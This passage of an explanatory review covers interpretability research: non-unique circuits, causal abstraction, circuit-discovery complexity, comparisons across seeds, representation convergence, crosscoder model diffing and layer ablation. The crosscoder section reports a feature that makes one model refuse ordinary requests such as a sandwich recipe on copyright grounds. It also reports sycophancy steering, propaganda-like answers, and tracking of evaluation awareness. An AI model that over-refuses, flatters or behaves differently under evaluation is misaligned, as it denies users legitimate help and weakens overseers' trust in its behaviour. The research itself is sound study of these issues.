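Normalization restricts some of these changes and permits others. With RMSNorm, the stream can rotate freely once the trained weights are folded into the next matrix, since rotating (3, 4) to (−4, 3) leaves its overall size the same. GPT-2's version first subtracts the average entry, which turns these vectors into (−0.5, 0.5) and (−3.5, 3.5). Their sizes now differ, so this version allows only rotations that leave the direction with all entries equal unchanged. Normalization also largely cancels the stream's overall size, so two equivalent networks can differ in that size.

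This kind of non-uniqueness is mostly harmless. Someone who explained a model and its rotated copy would give the same account with different coordinates.

### Two circuits in four neurons

Non-uniqueness is more serious when one network, with its weights fixed, has several explanations that differ in substance. Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises their results: in networks that had learned Boolean functions, they found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. They found multiple explanations whether they started with a circuit and then interpreted it, or started with an algorithm and then looked for it in the network.

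A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show how this happens. It takes two bits, a and b, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It does so whenever p + q + r − 2s is above 0.5:

| a, b | p = ReLU(a − b) | q = ReLU(b − a) | r = ReLU(a + b) | s = ReLU(a + b − 1) | p + q + r − 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
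| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 16 ways to keep some of the neurons and set the rest to zero, six get all four inputs right. The two smallest, {p, q} and {r, s}, share no neurons. The circuit {p, q} checks for "a without b" and "b without a", while {r, s} counts the ones and makes a correction if there are two.

Removing s alone breaks the network, because nothing then corrects r when it counts two ones. This ablation makes s look essential in the full network, although {p, q} works perfectly without it.

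Even {p, q} has two interpretations. The output could be "p or q" or "exactly one of p and q", and both match the circuit on all four inputs because p and q are never both active. We can distinguish them by patching. If we copy p's value from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), both neurons are active and the circuit outputs 1, which fits only "p or q".

Researchers can either accept several explanations, provided each one predicts the effects of the interventions they care about, or tighten the criteria until fewer qualify. In the example, a stricter test settled how to read {p, q}. But no test should choose between {p, q} and {r, s}, because the network contains both. Asking for the smallest circuit is a mistake here, because a complete account would describe both circuits and how they add up.

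### Alternative circuits in trained networks

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) measured circuit size in 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All of them had learned to output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, with 100% accuracy. Circuit size was the smallest number of hidden units whose activations, when copied from a run on another input, changed the answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. However, the 90% cutoff can exaggerate small differences, and in some networks circuit size changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

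In language models, researchers can search exhaustively only within a chosen group of components. An essay from Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary, using groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models.

The riddles had two steps, such as from the film to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

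Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 other cases. This difference is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. Activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Two separate subsets that can each disrupt an answer aren't necessarily two mechanisms for producing it.

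*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the number of possible circuits to prove that alternatives should be expected in large models. For example, 40 components have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If each component adds between −1 and 1 to the margin of one answer over another, every subset's total lies between −40 and 40. If that range is divided into 80,000 steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain the totals of more than 13 million subsets. When the model prefers its answer by a comfortable margin, such small differences in the total don't change which answer it prefers.

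This count alone doesn't show that the matching subsets agree with the full model, or that they share few components. According to the theorem, some set of circuits meets both conditions. But the theorem only establishes that such circuits exist, and a circuit that gets the right total by coincidence might fail when the prompt changes.

It is still unclear how different the alternative explanations are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that do the same job, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who reports only one of two interchangeable circuits has left out a duplicate, but if the circuits aren't interchangeable, the choice of analysis has changed the conclusion.

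### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. Causal abstraction defines a network as implementing an algorithm if one can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

The usual test is the interchange intervention. For the Mary-and-John task, one simple algorithm has a single intermediate variable, the order of the names. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the second name is repeated, so the algorithm outputs the first. In "Anna and Tom went to the store; Anna gave a drink to", the first is repeated, so it outputs the second. If the variable's value from the Anna sentence replaces its value in the Mary sentence, the algorithm should output "John". The researcher makes the matching swap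 in the network:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_Mary), with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_Anna))

The alignment map φ is a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that the variable has its own entries. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains φ by gradient descent to maximize this accuracy.

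The map has to be flexible enough to undo a rotation of the stream, or the test would depend on arbitrary coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when it can be any reversible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
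2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. If no two sentences produce the same activations, φ can identify the sentence, compute the order of the names, and put the result in the chosen entry and everything else in the spare ones. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can compute that the algorithm would output "John" and return an activation that leads the network to output "John". The test therefore succeeds whether or not the network computed the order of the names.

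Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a model's output layer may be unable to rank some tokens as most likely, though this seems rare in practice.

The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. A flexible map matched the name-order algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. It did the same for a model with 410 million weights at every stage of training, although that model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

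Findings that depend on simple maps can also disappear with more flexible ones. In a small network that had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal, the intermediate comparisons were much easier to find with linear maps in the first two layers than in the third. With nonlinear maps, there was no such difference. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer held those comparisons.

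In practice, though, the maps couldn't match everything. One algorithm for that task copies the first input and computes the rest in one step, and accuracy on it stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear maps were too small for it. In another experiment, a map trained on one set of names failed when tested on others. A map that has memorised names can match an untrained network, but that doesn't show how a trained network handles a new sentence.

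An obvious solution is to restrict the map. With linear maps, accuracy on the Mary-and-John task rose as the model learned the task, as it should in a test of mechanism. But the theory gives no reason to allow only linear maps, and some features, such as numbers laid out on a helix, may need another kind. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. As Sutter and colleagues say, researchers never resolved the same problem with flexible probes. Requiring the map to work on new inputs seems a better restriction, because it excludes memorisation without assuming how the network stores information.

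### How hard it is to find a circuit

A researcher who has chosen a criterion still has to find a circuit that meets it. One feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which can form about 10²² groups of six. Nobody can test them all, so the question is whether some other method could always find such a circuit without an exhaustive search.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of feed-forward layers. Among the problems they studied, they proved that it is NP-complete to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output for one particular input when every other neuron is removed. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer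 scientists believe that none exists.

| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that is sufficient for one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that is sufficient for every input | Harder still, under standard assumptions |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a few neurons to patch so that given inputs produce another input's output | NP-complete |
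| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time |

Finding a single circuit that works for every input is harder because even checking a proposed circuit may require going through all the inputs. The problem is no easier in general for shallow networks. Accepting a circuit that is only nearly the smallest does not help either, at least under any of the five definitions of "nearly" that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

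The last problem in the table is easy because the circuit doesn't have to be small. One can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. In the four-neuron network above, tested on all four inputs, the result depends on the order of removal. Removing p, then q, then r gives {r, s}, from which r can't be removed without changing the output. Removing r, then s, then p gives {p, q}. Removing s first changes the output immediately, so the procedure returns all four neurons.

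Adolfi and colleagues suggest that Conmy and colleagues' widely used automatic method from 2023 mostly finds circuits of this kind. The method removes components one at a time if doing so has little effect. This could explain why automatic methods often find circuits that are useful but contain superfluous parts or stop working on new inputs.

These proofs do not show that finding circuits in a trained language model is infeasible. They translate known hard problems into specially built networks, and training may produce networks whose structure makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the one-input problems can be translated into satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem that software can solve in many large practical cases. They doubt that trained networks have such a helpful structure, because current methods give inconsistent results. But this is weak evidence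 that the problem is hard, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

Narrower questions are also easier to answer. When a chosen set of neurons is small, it is easy to test whether a behaviour persists after removing any few of them, which is why Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons.

### Comparing explanations without writing them down

The test that Sun and Toneva calibrated on hand-written sorting and counting networks is based on defining two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

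Using variants altered only outside the circuit, they check whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second model, and do the same starting from the second. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, so a mere rotation doesn't count as a difference. After n rounds they compute

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

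where s is how many of the 2n comparisons favoured the model's own variant. If the two models really share a mechanism, the variant should win about half the time, so s is close to n and the score is near 1. With ten rounds, 11 wins out of 20 give 0.9. If the variant wins all 20, the score is 0.

Besides the tests on sorting and name prediction, they compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, as expected if predicting these relies on grammar. Articles and prepositions scored about the same as tokens in general. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the hand-written sorting algorithms, which were known to differ, scored almost as high.

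Sun and Toneva also prove that, under their definitions, similar activations are necessary and sufficient for two explanations to be equivalent. But the result of the test can depend on which circuit the researcher starts from. In the four-neuron network, a researcher who had found {p, q} would create variants by altering r and s, and one who had found {r, s} would alter p and q, so the two would be testing for different mechanisms.

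### What all the valid explanations share

These results show that passing the tests doesn't make an explanation the only correct one. They also show that a match is not evidence of mechanism when the map is unrestricted, and that no fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

These proofs don't affect what an intervention shows directly. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer, regardless of how many circuits could describe the change. The proofs also don't rule out a unique explanation in a particular case, up to rotation and reordering, if the criteria are strict enough and the network has no duplicate mechanisms. The disagreement over clock and pizza networks was partly about how strict those criteria should be.

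Researchers can also look for what the surviving explanations have in common. In the four-neuron network, only p and r are active on the input (1, 0), so every circuit that solves the task must include at least one of them. This holds whichever circuit a researcher finds first. For larger networks, Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit is intractable in the worst case.

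## Comparing the insides of two trained models

Nobody can fully explain a large model yet, but sometimes it would be enough to know how a new model differs from an older one. A developer could then look for unwanted tendencies in a new release before users run into them. This comparison is difficult because any two models differ inside, even if they have the same design and learned from the same text. Researchers can measure this background variation by training one model several times and changing only the random seed.

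### Training the same model again

The seed determines the starting weights and often the order of the training text. To study its effects, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million weights, adding nine runs at each size to the existing one. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely depended on the seed. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and the training loss had suddenly jumped in both.

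Two runs with the same accuracy may still get different questions right, so the researchers also measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ between a new run and the reference run peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If all four options were equally popular, a κ of 0.5 would mean the runs gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

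It seems odd that the runs agreed most when they had learned least. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, offer an explanation. They took five runs of each Pythia size and compared the probabilities each run gave to every possible next token, using the KL divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

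The average KL divergence between runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the runs are learning | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little: all tokens get similar probabilities | Steady |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | How to use longer contexts, including repeated patterns | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

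All the runs learned the same word frequencies, but they began to use context in different ways. The smallest models never really became similar again, and ended training about as different from one another as they were at the start.

Each run's predictions kept improving throughout, but two runs can improve and still grow apart. For example, if the next word is "web", both runs might at first give it a probability of 0.001 because that is roughly the word's frequency. Later they might both give it 0.3, but one puts most of the remaining probability on "net" and the other on "thread". In the experiments, the runs' predictions ended up most similar on frequent words and function words such as "the", and least similar on rare words.

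Models look much more alike on other measures. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used six seeds to train 18 small models of three designs (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV). Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention. For each seed, all three designs read the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities these models gave to a large set of words had a correlation of at least 0.93, across designs as well as seeds. The full study also includes older models and covers 1,418 "model instances", counting each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) separately.

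A correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds, because log-probabilities vary enormously between common and rare words, so any two models that have learned word frequencies will correlate to some extent. In this study, up to 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities could be predicted from a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar it is in meaning to its context. Fehlauer and colleagues note that two models could also differ in how strongly they favour likely words and still correlate almost perfectly. Even if Mamba's predictions are similar to a transformer's, it can't use the same circuits, because it has no attention heads.

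### Neurons and attention heads that recur

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and the scores were similar across seeds. The information is therefore about equally easy to decode from each run, though different neurons may carry it in each.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons directly. They ran 100 million tokens through five versions of GPT-2 that differed in their seeds. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly, and averaged those four correlations. Searching through tens of thousands of neurons will turn up a fairly good match by chance, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the result:

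excess correlation = average best match − average best match among random mixtures

A neuron counted as universal if its average best match exceeded its baseline by more than 0.5. With a baseline of 0.2, for example, a neuron needed an average best match above 0.7. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in a Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons were usually inactive and usually had a clear meaning. One responded to medical text and another to the token after a comma.

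The researchers acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. The method also requires a match to be between two individual neurons. Suppose one network has a single neuron for cars, and another has four neurons for four equally common kinds of car. If cars are rare in the text, the first neuron's correlation with each of the four is only about 0.5, so all five would fail the test, even though the networks respond to the same things. When Cammarata changed the size of his image models, they divided up cars in this way. Most neurons could therefore have a clear meaning in their own network without having a counterpart in another.

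The neurons that recur across models matter to the models' predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that these universal neurons appeared early and that more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them clearly raised the loss.

Attention heads are easier to compare, because every head produces a table of attention weights over the same tokens. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with 26 designs, usually 50 times each. They matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another run, as measured by the cosine similarity of their tables. In an eight-layer model, average similarity was close to 1 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models, and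 letting heads match across layers helped only slightly. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

The lowest possible similarity is well above zero because the first token can only attend to itself, which gives every head the same first row. In a two-token prompt, the second token might attend entirely to the first token in one head and entirely to itself in another. Written out row by row, the two heads' tables are then (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.5 although the heads do opposite things. The shared row has less effect on the cosine in longer prompts, which may partly explain why measured stability fell as prompts got longer.

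Weight decay steadily shrinks a model's weights during training. Switching to an optimizer that applies it differently made heads considerably more alike across seeds. Whether a circuit reappears in a retrained model may therefore depend partly on a setting that has little effect on performance.

Some differences between seeds are still unexplained. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how structure develops inside a small model. The maps for four seeds looked very similar overall, but one part went through a particular stage in only two of them. The researchers didn't study the other seeds as closely and say they don't know what caused the difference.

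### Comparing representations instead of neurons

Two networks may represent the same information along different directions, as a rotated copy of a model does, so individual neurons are a poor guide to what they share. One solution is to fit a linear map M that predicts one model's activations from the other's:

x_B ≈ M x_A

As with a probe, researchers have to test the map M on inputs they didn't use to fit it. Stitching is a more demanding test, which uses such a map to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that some networks joined this way lost little performance.

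Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, needs no fitted map. Suppose the rows of X are one model's activations for n inputs, the rows of Y are the other model's activations for the same inputs, and each column has had its average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One can get the same number by computing the dot product between every pair of inputs in each model, which gives two n × n tables, and taking the cosine between the tables. The models can therefore have different widths. The score runs from 0 to 1, and, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, it ignores rotation and any change of scale that applies to all directions equally.

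It does not ignore a change of scale in one direction only. Take four prompts: an English question about an animal, an English statement about a city, a French statement about an animal and a French question about a city. Let each model have two activations, which are 1 or −1 depending on the prompt's language, topic or form (question or statement), sometimes multiplied by a constant:

| Model A | Model B | What they share | CKA |
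|---|---|---|---|
| language, topic | −2 × topic, 2 × language | Both properties | 1 |
| language, topic | language, form | Language only | 0.5 |
| language, topic | 10 × language, topic | Both properties | 0.71 |
| 10 × language, topic | 10 × language, form | Language only | 0.9999 |

In the last two rows, the pair that shares everything scores much lower than the pair that shares only one property. CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so a single direction with very high variance can determine the score.

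*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) score arbitrarily close to zero. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can also lower the score. However, CKA became popular because, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), it could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds when several earlier measures couldn't.

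### Whether capable models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable. The main evidence was that better language models had representations more like those of vision models, even though the language models learned from text and the vision models from images.

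*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of this trend comes from the size of the models. CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations. For n inputs and activations that are independent random numbers in d dimensions, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for a width of 256 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations because they vary less evenly than random numbers, but it still makes wider models look more alike.

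Depth adds a second bias because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs, so that one model's activation for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other's activation for a caption about a bridge. They used the same shuffle for all layers, took the highest score, and repeated this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

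(actual score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

If τ is 0.80, calibration reduces a raw CKA of 0.85 to 0.25. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, compared using 1,024 images with matching text, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after.

For another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. This measure finds the ten inputs each model treats as most similar to a given input, then counts how many appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share only about 1% of these neighbours, whatever their width. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

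*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure compares only each input's closest neighbours and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers all the inputs and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. It connects each model's inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the connections the two trees share. After calibration, agreement on this measure also generally rose with the models' ability.

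They then gave each shared connection less weight if the models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

Here D_A and D_B are the rescaled distances in the two models, and τ now controls how strict the comparison is. As the comparison became stricter, agreement fell and the trend with ability flattened, for both neighbours and trees. Low agreement at the strictest settings is unsurprising, since at τ = 0.01 a 1% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.37. The flattening trend is more informative, because it suggests that precise distances do not match much better between more capable models.

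Part of the dispute is over what the original hypothesis claimed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's idealised mathematical version implies agreement on distances, but the nearest-neighbour measure used to support it does not test distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the reported link between performance and similarity was limited to nearest neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, accepts that models might converge on a shared statistical model but rejects the inference from this to a single underlying reality.

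The experiments by Gröger's and You's groups compare vision models with language models, so they don't directly measure how much two language models have in common. Even if two models arrange inputs similarly, that wouldn't show that they compute in the same way. The clock and pizza networks both placed numbers on circles, but researchers still disagree about whether the two networks used the same algorithm.

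### How a crosscoder lists differences

A similarity score says how much two models differ, but not in what respect. A crosscoder is meant to supply that. It is a sparse autoencoder with one list of features for both models, and it works as follows:

1. Run the same text through models A and B, and save an activation from each at matching points, x_A and x_B. If the models split text into different tokens, align stretches of text that cover the same words.
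2. Multiply each activation by its own encoder matrix, average the results, and keep only the largest entries. This gives one list of feature strengths, f.
3. Use f to rebuild both activations, with a separate decoder for each model: x̂_A = D_A f and x̂_B = D_B f.
4. Train all the matrices to reduce the total error, ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖².

Each feature then has a direction in each model, a in A and b in B. The usual test for whether it belongs to only one of them compares the lengths of these directions:

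R = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

A value of 0.5 suggests a shared feature, while values near 1 or 0 suggest that it is exclusive to A or B.

Before 2026, published uses of crosscoders compared a model with a further-trained version of itself. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extended the method to models with different architectures. One difficulty was that training favours shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the error for both. In an ordinary crosscoder comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

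They therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features for A, features for B and shared features, and left the rest of the method unchanged. An exclusive feature for A cannot read from B's activations or help rebuild them, so R is exactly 1. This version rebuilt the activations as well as an ordinary crosscoder, explaining about 82% of their variance, but it would miss differences in the remaining 18%.

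### What the exclusive features did

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. To check that the shared features matched across the models, they took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and used those features to translate it into a direction in Qwen's activations. Adding the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

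They then compared two pairs of models. The second consisted of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-8B that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. These were the main exclusive features they found:

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers on sensitive topics |
| Qwen3-8B | Narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad | Official Chinese positions, even in reply to unrelated prompts |
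| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | The model calls itself ChatGPT |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal over copyright | Refuses even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers |

Subtracting a feature often had the opposite effect. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but gave a more truthful answer when the researchers subtracted the Party feature. Subtracting the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS from refusing, though the "copyrighted" text it then produced was mostly invented. The copyright feature was the most surprising discovery because the researchers hadn't known about that difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features. They also found the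 Party feature in the DeepSeek-trained model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the finding is weaker as a replication than it may seem.

Steering shows that a feature affects the model that has it. To test whether the other model lacked it, the researchers trained a linear map between the two models' activations without using the crosscoder. They translated each feature's direction with this map, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The political, identity and copyright features they highlighted all had an exclusivity score of 5, the maximum. On 30 prompts chosen for the purpose, the Party feature strongly affected Qwen but hardly affected Llama, and the American feature did the reverse.

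This is good evidence that the map couldn't translate the features, but the map may be at fault. It minimises the average error over general text, and a rarely active feature contributes little to that error, so the map could translate it badly without noticeably raising the average. The researchers call the score a proxy and say that a feature can be exclusive to one model without the concept being exclusive to it. Llama may represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

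Most of the supposedly exclusive features didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the researchers recommend using the method for initial screening. Results also varied with the crosscoder's random seed, as they do with ordinary sparse autoencoders. The broad Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in only two.

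### Features that only look exclusive

Many early crosscoders used a penalty on total feature strength instead of keeping only the largest entries:

penalty = λ Σ f × (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

This can erase a shared feature from the reconstruction of the model where it is weaker. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to model A's activation and 0.08 to B's, and λ = 0.2. For A, the penalty only shrinks the reconstruction to 0.9, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For B, the best reconstruction u minimises (0.08 − u)² + 0.2u. Any positive u increases the penalty more than it reduces the squared error, so the best value is 0. The feature then has an R of 1, as if B lacked it.

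A rotated feature can cause a similar mistake. Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and both models always represent it with strength 1. Anyone who looked for A's direction in B would find nothing there. A crosscoder can handle the rotation because it has two decoders, but it can do so in two ways:

| Solution | Directions in A and B | R | Active entries | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
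| One shared feature | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 2λ |
| Two exclusive features | (1, 0) and none; none and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 2 | 2λ |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly and incur the same penalty, so training does not favour the shared one. Limiting the number of active entries does favour it, because the exclusive pair uses two entries instead of one.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied these problems in 2025 by comparing the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which had only learned to predict text, with the chat version made from it. A crosscoder with the older penalty made many features look specific to the chat model when the base model had them too. Limiting the number of active features greatly reduced this error. The features that still looked specific to the chat model included ones for false information, personal questions and various reasons to refuse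 a request.

Jiralerspong and Bricken adopted the same limit, but their design reserves space for exclusive features. This brings back some of the risk, because training will fill that space whether or not the models differ. They tested the design on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It found more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts and features that matched no concept at all. They consider this acceptable for a safety audit, since a researcher can reject a false positive later but can't investigate a feature that never appeared. In early trials on a model and its fine-tuned version, however, they had trouble isolating the real differences.

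### From a difference to its cause

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the exclusive features come from. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B have different developers, architectures, tokenizers, training data and post-training. Qwen's Party feature could come from Chinese web pages, examples of approved answers, or both. Steering can't show which, because the feature would have the same effect on the output whatever its origin.

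A model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture and earlier training, so comparing them narrows the possible causes of any difference. If a feature really is new in the chat version of Gemma, something in the later training produced it, though the comparison doesn't identify which examples were responsible. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses such comparisons to track how signs of evaluation awareness emerged during training.

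Even comparing seeds can fail to isolate the cause of a difference. The PolyPythias runs changed both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so either could explain a difference between two runs. The runs would still be a useful baseline for crosscoders. If two seeds of the same model yielded as many "exclusive" features as two unrelated models did, most of those features would be weak evidence about the effects of design or data.

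Michaelov and colleagues came closer to isolating a structural cause with their 18 models, because for each seed they trained all three designs on the same text in the same order. But they compared only the models' outputs, which were nearly the same, and not how each design produced them.

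## Removing or altering one part of a trained model

A researcher who removes one part of a single trained model, instead of comparing two models, knows exactly what she changed. But the size of the part does not reliably predict the effect. Some language models still make most of the same predictions after losing a whole layer, with tens of millions of weights, while others stop producing sensible text after losing one weight.

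### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, so that the stream passed unchanged from the layer below to the layer above. In a second experiment, they swapped neighbouring layers. They did not retrain the models after either change. With some exceptions at the two ends of the network, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 72% to 95% of tokens, and models with more layers were less affected.

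Part of the reason is that layers add to the stream instead of replacing it. If G₁ and G₂ are the updates from two neighbouring layers, then

normal order: h + G₁(h) + G₂(h + G₁(h))

swapped: h + G₂(h) + G₁(h + G₂(h))

When the updates G₁ and G₂ from two layers are both small compared with the stream h, running the layers in either order gives roughly h + G₁(h) + G₂(h). Deleting a layer removes one update, and it did more damage than swapping two layers. Lad and colleagues also suspect that a shared stream leads training to spread a prediction over many short paths, which would fit the evidence for self-repair.

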